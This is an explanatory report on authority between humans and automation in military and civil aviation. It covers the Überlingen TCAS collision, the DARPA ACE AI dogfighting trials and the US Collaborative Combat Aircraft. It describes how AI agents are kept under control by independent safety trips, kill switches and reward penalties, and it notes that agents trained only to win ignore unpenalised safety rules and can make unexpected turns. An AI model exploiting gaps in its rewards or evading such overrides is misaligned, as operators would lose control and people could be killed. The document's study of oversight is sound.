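Auto GCAS acts on the controls directly, so it can overrule the pilot. Airliners carry a different system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which only gives the pilots instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, TCAS instructed one crew to do the opposite of what an air traffic controller had just told them. The official account is the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

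TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out whether any of them is on a collision course. At high altitude, it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The design assumes each crew will start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

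A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, where controllers in Zurich managed the airspace.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen and cut his telephone lines to neighbouring centres. He spent much of the last five minutes dealing with a delayed Airbus and trying to use a backup telephone that did not work. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen but could not get through to warn Zurich.

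| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew has begun to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the captain obeys | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent | Does not hear the report |
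| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | | |

When the first "climb" sounded, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out. The instructor, whom the investigators considered the pilot in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot had no official duties on that flight, and nobody pursued his objection. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The instructor's choice was not reckless. The controller had mentioned crossing traffic, so he seemed to have understood the problem and chosen a solution. His second order interrupted the crew's discussion and appeared to confirm the decision. But the controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. He told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right and still at 36,000 feet, when it was to their left and already descending.

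The written rules left room for pilots to follow either the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's manual called obedience to air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority". The Boeing's crew had trained in simulators to follow TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots had no simulator practice with it. The BFU thinks the Tupolev's pilots would also have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

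### Why the machine's instruction now comes first

The collision happened because the two crews followed different authorities, and it would probably have been avoided if both had given priority to either one. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when it was hit, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level. The aircraft would also have separated if the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed.

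That supports having one rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should put the machine first. The BFU argues that TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when the normal methods of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are not working well enough. By then there is no time to consult the controller. TCAS also coordinates the two manoeuvres, which a controller who is late, busy or looking at an old radar picture may fail to do.

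A similar near-collision had happened in Japan on 31 January 2001. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller even though their TCAS instruction was to climb, while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS instruction. The 747 avoided a collision by diving so sharply that nine people on board were seriously injured. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL was preparing when the Überlingen collision happened, also describes a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

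In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so is too dangerous, whether a contrary order comes before, during or after it. ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, effective that November, which stress the importance of following an advisory and never manoeuvring in the opposite direction. The BFU's final report repeated the safety exception, so the pilot keeps some discretion but may not simply follow whichever instruction seems more convincing.

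Controllers also have a duty once a pilot reports that the aircraft is following TCAS: they must stop trying to change its path until the pilot reports the end of the manoeuvre. This was already the rule in 2002, but it depended on a radio message. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls at first and then found the frequency busy, so his crew's report came 23 seconds after the advisory. An override is much safer when the person overruled knows about it, and the BFU recommended that aircraft send TCAS advisories to controllers automatically.

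### When the override is wrong

The obvious objection is that an automatic override can itself cause the accident, as the Boeing's flight illustrates. Its crew followed TCAS, but when they obeyed its instruction to descend faster, the height difference between the two aircraft shrank because the Tupolev was descending too. TCAS could reverse its instructions only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev stayed too close in height to meet these conditions, which the designers had set to prevent frequent reversals that would have made pilots trust the system less. A later version of TCAS, published in 2008, allows reversals in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or descending together.

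The priority rule requires only that the machine be right more often than the alternatives in a very narrow situation. Auto GCAS keeps the situation narrow by design. It can make only one kind of manoeuvre, for a few seconds, after checking its data, and the pilot can cancel it. These limits make errors rarer and usually less harmful. Most mistaken activations would surprise the pilot and lose some height and speed. In combat the consequences could be worse, since a sudden climb might expose the aircraft to an enemy radar or take it towards another aircraft in the formation.

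The more an automatic system controls, the more important it is that the pilot can cancel it. An emergency landing system has to choose a runway and fly the whole approach. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes one that switched itself on when a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure, then landed the aircraft near Denver. The emergency was real, but both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They let the system continue because of ice, mountains and poor visibility, and they could have noticed if it had chosen badly.

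### How far the lessons reach

Ground avoidance is the easiest part to transfer to an uncrewed wingman. The terrain map is on board, so jamming the command link does not disable the system. With no pilot on board, human tolerance does not limit how hard the aircraft can pull up. But the system still needs an accurate position. If jamming also disrupts navigation, the do-no-harm rule may require the system to disengage while the lead pilot can't help.

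Avoiding other aircraft is harder to transfer. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and combat aircraft may turn theirs off to hide their position. An enemy might also forge transponder replies to make a wingman turn or dive. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a companion system for fighters that avoids midair collisions. The pilots of nearby fighters need to know in advance which way a wingman will move and which order it will follow, whatever system it uses. Überlingen supports one fixed rule for the whole formation, although that rule would not settle a conflict between two people with authority over the wingman.

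Choices about the mission differ from collision avoidance because reaching the last moment to act does not show that the wingman should act. In the hypothetical patrol over the sea, a second contact heads for the tanker while the wingman is identifying the first. Software could calculate the last moment at which the wingman could still turn and intercept the second contact, and waiting until then would give the lead pilot as much time as possible to decide. But turning might still be wrong, because another fighter might already be covering the tanker, or the lead pilot might think the first contact more dangerous.

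Auto GCAS can rely on almost no pilot wanting to hit the ground, and TCAS on neither crew wanting to collide. There is no such shared answer when the wingman and the lead pilot disagree over the tanker. The disagreement also doesn't show that the pilot is mistaken, because the pilot may have information that the wingman lacks. Giving the wingman priority whenever it detects danger would be even worse, because air forces want wingmen partly so that they can send them into danger. An aircraft that could overrule every risky order would be of little use. Firing a weapon cannot be undone, and is even less like the collision cases.

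Operators sometimes want an aircraft to hit the ground. In 2009, controllers deliberately steered the damaged Reaper into an Afghan mountainside. A version of Auto GCAS that nobody could switch off would have pulled the aircraft up if it could still climb. An uncrewed wingman therefore needs a cancel command that works by radio. This command needs stricter authentication than an ordinary change of route, because a forged one could help an enemy crash the aircraft.

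## AI air-combat trials with a pilot on board

Auto GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds and performs one manoeuvre, whereas the AI in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) flew an F-16 through entire mock dogfights. A safety pilot on board could take control at once. DARPA began the programme in 2019 because it wanted pilots to trust software with close-range flying so that they could focus on the wider battle.

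A dogfight is a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. Fighter pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences. DARPA applied the same order to software, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes one of the programme's early agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions).

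### A contest without safety rules

Eight teams entered agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest that ended in August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest's purpose as finding out whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres at all. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that hosted the final.

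The agent in the 2021 paper contained several policies that each turned information about the fight into control movements. Its developers trained each policy for a different part of a fight, such as attack or defence, and another part of the software selected which to use from moment to moment.

Heron's victory is weak evidence that an AI agent can fly safely. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the winning agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. In a simulator, an agent can fly straight at its opponent for a better shot, and the only consequence of a collision is losing the fight. DARPA next had to put similar software into an aircraft with people on board.

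### Turning flight-safety rules into training

ACE's agents learned by reinforcement learning. An agent tries control movements in a simulator and earns a numerical reward when the fight goes well. A training program then adjusts the agent to make the choices that led to reward more likely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, as saying that the agents taught themselves in "billions" of simulations instead of studying reports of human fights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day, in which the best agents faced increasingly capable opponents.

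An agent trained solely to win learns to avoid only what the simulator penalizes. Hefron said the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added them before live flight. Human pilots also practise dogfights under training rules, because the exercise is dangerous even without live weapons. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, pointed to dozens of midair collisions among American F-16s and F/A-18s over a few decades.

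DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists the Pentagon's requirements for the AI agents. Agents had to keep the aircraft within its speed, angle and load limits, and avoid the ground and other aircraft. They also had to obey combat training rules, respect weapons engagement zones and have a clear line of fire, which the Pentagon classed as ethical requirements. According to Shield AI, two of the limits were a minimum height of 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) and a minimum distance of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) from other aircraft. The company calls these "knock-it-off" criteria, after the radio call that stops a practice fight.

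Engineers can put such a rule into training as a penalty, which subtracts reward when the agent breaks the rule, or as a limit, which blocks the action or ends the fight. A penalty is easy to add, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose that shooting down the opponent earns 10 points and flying too close loses 1. An agent that maximises its average score will fly too close whenever doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. If the penalty is 100 points, breaking the rule deliberately always lowers the agent's average score. But a manoeuvre with a 5% risk of breaking it by accident now loses 5 points on average, half the value of a victory, so the agent may avoid fighting.

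Shield AI wanted its ACE agents to shoot down the opponent in more than 90% of the fights they began with the advantage and to lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive, with "near-zero" safety violations. When an agent did something wrong in simulation, the training process corrected it. Valpiani said live flights began only once the software was routinely safe in simulation. The Johns Hopkins APL team also checked the agents against the safety and training rules on the ground before flights, to find problems early.

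During early flights, test pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed too fast when attacking with its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company, judging its own product, reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The pilots had the most influence over the agent's tactics between flights, when they could explain what was wrong and nobody had to react within a second.

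### Who could take control of the X-62A

The test aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School had used for more than two decades to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In 2022, engineers gave it more computing power to run AI agents but left its old protective system unchanged. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and passes control to the safety pilot.

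Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in ACE. He told The Air Current that a pilot almost has to "take a breath" after a trip, because the situation still seems to be getting worse before it slowly improves. The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, using a switch that worked independently of it, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

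The safety trip gives control of the aircraft to a human, which is the reverse of what Auto GCAS does. It is also an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor tracks a complex controller and replaces its output when a safety limit is near.

The trips had to be independent of the agent because nobody could prove that the agents were safe. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no route to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). With the trips in place, Gray rated every ACE test as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The trips also sped up the programme. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which tested its own agents on the X-62A, could change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. ACE's engineers loaded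 new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off.

When the safety pilot used the switch, the agent's commands stopped reaching the controls, whatever the agent had calculated about the fight. The pilot's control therefore did not depend on the agent deferring, estimating whether the pilot was better informed, or waiting for a decision. This is the most dependable kind of human authority over a machine, but it works only while the human is awake, attentive and connected to the controls.

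### From simulated opponents to a real one

AI agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022, in 12 flights that ACE shared with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). The opponents and weapons were simulated. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied ACE's agents. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, and saved a year or more by skipping them.

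The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Over that period the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. (Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, but Kohler's official account counts 21 in total.)

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally met the other aircraft nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which is probably their combined speed. If so, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. At that point, a safety pilot would have had very little time to recognise a mistake, reach for the switch and turn away. Much of the protection therefore had to come from earlier decisions, such as the distance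 limit, the automatic trips and the gradual order of the tests.

Defense News (2024) reports that two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents, and never had to take over. Kohler says only that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Neither account covers the automatic trips, which can disconnect an agent before a pilot decides to. Outsiders would also need a count of those trips to judge how often the agents needed intervention.

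The Debrief, an online magazine, quotes Valpiani as saying that the agents broke none of the training rules during the flights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if each flight had carried a 13% chance of a violation, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. The risk per engagement was probably much lower, since each flight included many tests. But the engineers kept changing the software, so the flights did not all test the same agent.

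Officials refused to say publicly who won the dogfights. Fortune (2024) reported in May, after about two dozen more such flights, that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A that month while AI controlled it.

Drawing on ACE, Kendall told a defence conference in December 2023 that people could supervise AI in combat, but that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He said a very good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, while the AI needs a microsecond. His argument is persuasive for the flight path in a dogfight, because no lead pilot could steer a wingman through a turning fight by radio. But most decisions are less urgent. The decision to join the fight, for example, can wait several seconds or minutes. The decision to fire can be as urgent as a turn, but the AI's faster reaction does not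 establish that the target is hostile.

### Watching pilots watch the AI

DARPA also wanted to know whether a pilot could leave the flying to an agent and concentrate on managing a battle. Pilots asked about trust after a flight may misremember, and their answers come too late to help during the fight. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory therefore put sensors in the cockpits of two-seat L-29 training jets to record pilots' physical responses in flight.

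Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report a live-flight experiment from the same university. Nine pilots took part in the experiment, which had nine combat scenarios. In each scenario, the pilot worked as a mission manager while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and measured their mental workload and their performance on the management task.

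The team then looked for signs of trust in whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot looked up to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. A pilot who distrusts the agent should check it often and have less attention left for the battle. The team compared these signs with conventional trust questionnaires and concluded that it could measure potential indicators of trust during the flight.

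Researchers could not yet tell from these measures whether a pilot's trust was well founded, too high or too low. A pilot who never disengages the agent may have judged it correctly or stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, researchers also need to know how likely the agent was to make a mistake at each moment, because ignoring a reliable agent is a good use of attention, while ignoring an unreliable one could be fatal.

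The set-up may also have affected the pilots' trust. According to *Automating Flight Control*, a web article about the programme, the AI in the L-29 flights only generated commands, and a safety pilot on board carried them out. Participants who knew this had a good reason to relax that was unrelated to the AI.

In a later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an agent appeared to fly the aircraft, though its control was only simulated. On some runs, an "attention calibration system" helped participants divide their attention between the agent and their other work. Their performance and trust were higher on these runs, and their workload was lower.

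Better performance with less effort is useful. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. This matters more because DARPA, whose programme aimed to increase trust, partly funded the study.

These experiments examined when a human should defer to the machine. A wingman's designers must also decide when the machine should defer to the human, and the pilot's trust matters there too. A lead pilot who has stopped checking on a wingman is poorly placed to correct it, so that pilot's instructions may deserve less weight than those of a pilot who has been watching closely. The studies suggest that software could use eye movements and workload to estimate how closely a pilot is watching, but sending the estimate to the wingman would require another message over the same vulnerable link.

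### Missiles, live sensors and a larger fleet

The dogfights left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face enemies who interfered with it, and that it flew only air-to-air missions. Later flights have addressed some of these limitations.

During 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the team trained the agents in simplified simulations with random variations and then tested them on the X-62A. One person on board called a test flight "extremely nauseating". The random variations are meant to make an agent less likely to fail when the real aircraft behaves differently from all the simulated ones.

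In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing tested AI for combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and shared data because they cannot see the enemy. Helsing's agent, Centaur, first took control of a Gripen E fighter on 28 May 2025, with a safety pilot in the cockpit. According to Saab, the agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire, so it did not control the weapons. On the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

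Saab also said that the testers varied the starting distances and speeds and disabled command-and-control data in some of the set-ups. The set-ups without that data came closer to degraded communication than ACE's dogfights did, since the agent had less outside information. They do not show what the agent would do if an order failed to arrive, because the person with authority over it was in the same aircraft.

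The X-62A began using live sensor data in April 2026. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that an agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, steering the X-62A into position with data from an infrared sensor that tracked a T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data, which is usually cleaner than sensor data. The intercepts are relevant to degraded communication because a wingman that has lost its link will depend on its own sensors.

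A second project, Have Holidays, ran alongside the intercepts and is closer to the question of authority. Engineers installed an agent from an outside company and tested rules meant to keep it within limits set by operators. If such rules work for any supplier's agent, an air force would not have to rely on each company to train its agent to obey such limits. Ryan's report does not give results for the rules.

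The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, so the VENOM project (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets AI fly them. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that the modified aircraft began check flights in June 2026 and that an AI agent controlled one in the air a month later, while a pilot on board monitored the agent. DARPA (2026) says that the kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged and lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

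DARPA plans to use these aircraft in ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), to test groups of agents beyond visual range. By September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI dogfights within visual range as routine and longer-range fights as the next step. VENOM's flights that July had shown that an agent could fly a standard F-16, but the planned flights with several aircraft had not yet taken place.

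AIR's aims are much closer to the problems a wingman faces when its link is bad. The 2025 paper on training environments lists partial observability, where an agent sees only part of the situation, and concept drift, where patterns learned in training stop holding. A wingman that has not heard from its lead pilot for ten minutes faces both of these problems.

### Without anyone in the cockpit

The safety pilots in the X-62A, the Gripen E and the VENOM F-16s could take control without a radio link. They could feel the aircraft move, see outside and reach the controls. A lead pilot in another aircraft would see a symbol on a display and send a command that might arrive late. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, each second of delay brings two aircraft more than 500 metres closer. The safety pilots' clean record therefore does not show that a remote override would work as well.

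On the X-62A, an automatic trip steadies the aircraft and hands control to the pilot on board. The trips would still work on an uncrewed wingman without a link, but they would have to hand control to another program, which would then decide whether to circle, go home or return to the task. The ACE flights did not test that decision.

Gray argues that ACE's lessons apply to any task that people might give an autonomous system. He has a good case for the test methods, since independent limits and quick software updates should help with reconnaissance as much as with dogfights. Skill and judgement transfer less readily. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating military AI as one thing, because objections to one kind of system do not always apply to another. The same is true of successes, so an agent's skill at turning in a dogfight is not evidence that it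 can recognise when its lead pilot has information it lacks.

The VENOM aircraft offer a fairly safe way to collect such evidence. A lead pilot in a second F-16 could command the agent by radio, while a safety pilot sat in the AI-flown aircraft and intervened only in an emergency. Testers could then delay, drop or contradict the lead pilot's orders and record what the agent did. The Have Raider II flights of 2017 included a simpler version of this test, in which the link was lost.

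## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The U.S. Air Force's first two types of collaborative combat aircraft have no cockpit, so nobody on board can take over when the software makes a mistake. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. In 2026 the Air Force ordered both into production, as the FQ-42 and FQ-44. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Their main job is to carry extra missiles for crewed fighters.

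### How a tap on a tablet becomes a turn

To have a wingman patrol a box of airspace, the lead pilot enters the task on a tablet, and a data link carries it to the wingman's mission autonomy software. That software works out where to turn and passes the manoeuvres to the flight software. The wingman also sends messages back so the pilot can check that it is carrying out the task.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is developing tactics for the aircraft. In *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript of a conference panel, he calls mission autonomy "the pilot in the seat". His unit treats the autonomy much like a student pilot, checking first that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft.

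The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight software, but a different company can write the mission autonomy. The two work together because both follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned technical standard. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes A-GRA as a set of standard interfaces and reference code, with a development kit for suppliers.

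This separation lets suppliers update tactics without affecting the aircraft's airworthiness, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. It also saves time. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, reports that replacing an operator's interface used to take four months and now takes less than five hours. On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's Lattice mid-flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that Lattice then carried out the same test points.

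Two programs could both comply with A-GRA, the common interface, and still behave differently. After a minute of silence, one might turn for home while the other finished its patrol. Jensen said that the different mission autonomy programs and aircraft are "not equal". The Air Force has put six software suppliers under contract, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to become the main supplier for the first aircraft, with a choice due by summer 2027. A lead pilot could therefore learn how one program behaves and later fly with another. Merlin Labs is contributing to the part of A-GRA that deals with faults, failures and changes of mission, according to FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*, and this may bring some standardisation.

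### Who decides, and what happens in silence

The operator sets the task and its limits, and the software chooses how to move within them. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, expects software to eventually control the whole flight, from engine start to the return to base. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) makes two exceptions, for selecting targets and using weapons.

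Anduril showed journalists a simple version of this division in 2024, using four small jets as stand-ins. An operator on the ground ordered one jet to intercept a simulated Chinese fighter, and the other three closed the gap in the patrol by themselves. The interceptor made its mock kill only after the operator gave permission. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* notes that only policy requires this permission. The software could fire without it, so the safeguard depends on Air Force orders and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

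Officials have said much less about who controls the sensors. Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, describes the first batch of aircraft as weapons carriers and expects a later batch to add sensors and perhaps electronic warfare equipment. If the early aircraft depend on the fighter's radar for target information, a broken link will cut off that information as well as their orders.

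Kendall also made the clearest public statement about lost links, in September 2024, while he was still in office. He said that an aircraft that lost its link would return to base by default and would not fight "uncontrolled". He also wanted armed wingmen to have line-of-sight communications, meaning a direct radio path not blocked by terrain or the curve of the Earth. Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024) quotes him as conceding that returning to base takes the aircraft out of the fight.

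Kendall's rule is safe as far as weapons are concerned. It is close to what a Reaper does and has the same weakness, since jamming can send the aircraft home. The return flight can also be dangerous. Jensen said that in a strike force of 150 aircraft, everyone has to trust the uncrewed ones to stay at their assigned altitudes, and that in training a wingman heading home must not fly into someone else's airspace.

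The service has not said publicly whether Kendall's default still applies to the production aircraft, how long a silence must last before the aircraft turns back, or whether a wingman may still fire if the link breaks between the pilot's approval and the launch. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), a general told reporters that the requirements, including those for communications, were classified. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew the timeout would know how long to jam, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the arrangement.

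The companies describe more ambitious software. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told TWZ, in *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*, that this kind of technology can carry out the commander's intent without a remote pilot, communications or GPS. His claim is compatible with Kendall's rule, because an air force can require an aircraft to return even if its software could continue. Anduril was more cautious in 2024. When journalists asked what its four jets would do if they lost contact with each other, it said this needed more software development.

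### What the flights have tested

The public accounts of the programme's flights describe orders that arrived over working links. None reports that testers delayed, jammed or cut a link to see what the wingman would do.

The flights built up to a fighter pilot commanding one of the new aircraft. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In February 2026, a person on the ground used Collins's software to command a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. That summer, both types flew beside crewed fighters, but the fighters did not control them.

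In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the official description of the pilot as a "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single aircraft. The YFQ-44A's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The test matters more than the earlier ones because the Air Force intends to use this arrangement in war. But the announcement did not describe any conflict between the pilot's orders and the software's own calculations, so the reported flight shows that the wingman can follow orders but provides little evidence of whether it would defer in such a conflict.

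By November, several aircraft had flown together under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026). Flying as a group adds links between the wingmen, but no test of a failure in any of those links was reported.

The missile tests have a similar limit. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile without a live warhead. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by December the YFQ-42A had also fired its first missile, from its internal weapons bay. These firings show that the aircraft can launch a missile, but they don't test the operator's authority. That would require withdrawing permission at the last moment, or breaking the link just after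 giving it.

The July announcement also described a complete attack on a simulated target beyond line of sight, but didn't give a date for it. If the orders also travelled beyond line of sight, they must have gone through a satellite or a relay instead of the direct radio link Kendall had wanted in 2024. A satellite or relay adds delay and another point of failure.

Jensen's unit ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California in spring 2026. The unit's own personnel flew the sorties, rather than engineers or test pilots. The base's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* describes the aim as refining the procedures for deploying and supporting the aircraft in a contested environment. That aim is mostly logistical, and the base did not report jamming the link. In September, Trevithick reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale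 Exercise* that the aircraft would join a much larger exercise, Emerald Flag.

The programme's only reported crash occurred on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A came down shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. Investigators found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* says the autopilot belongs to the flight software, which is separate from the mission autonomy. The crash did not involve lost orders, and perfect deference by the mission autonomy would not have helped, because an order to turn or climb is useful only if the flight software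 can carry it out.

### Search and the unexpected turn

Search flew the ground-controlled MQ-9 before he became a test pilot. In autumn 2025 his job was to take control of the aircraft if its mission autonomy went wrong. He writes that a single keystroke changed his work from flying to something like handling a dog. The software then chose the manoeuvres while he supervised it.

On the first live flight of the mission autonomy in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold a height and speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a defined area of the map. This would be easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot with fixed rules, but the aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn". He stepped in and commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn that could lead to a midair collision. An expert on the software was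 on call throughout, which a pilot in combat can't count on.

Aircrews have traditionally treated surprising behaviour as a malfunction and stopped it. Search thinks this habit will waste the new aircraft's potential, because their software may find good solutions that the operator did not expect. He wants operators to expect surprises and "judge them on their merits".

His example is a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot adjusts the route slightly, with little effect. The software has many more options and may cut across the area instead of following its edge, because this covers more ground. An operator who sees the wingman leave the expected path might think it has failed. The turn is faulty if the aircraft is about to cross the boundary or hit someone, but only surprising if it stays within its limits and searches the area better. The two cases can look the same on a display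 for the first few seconds.

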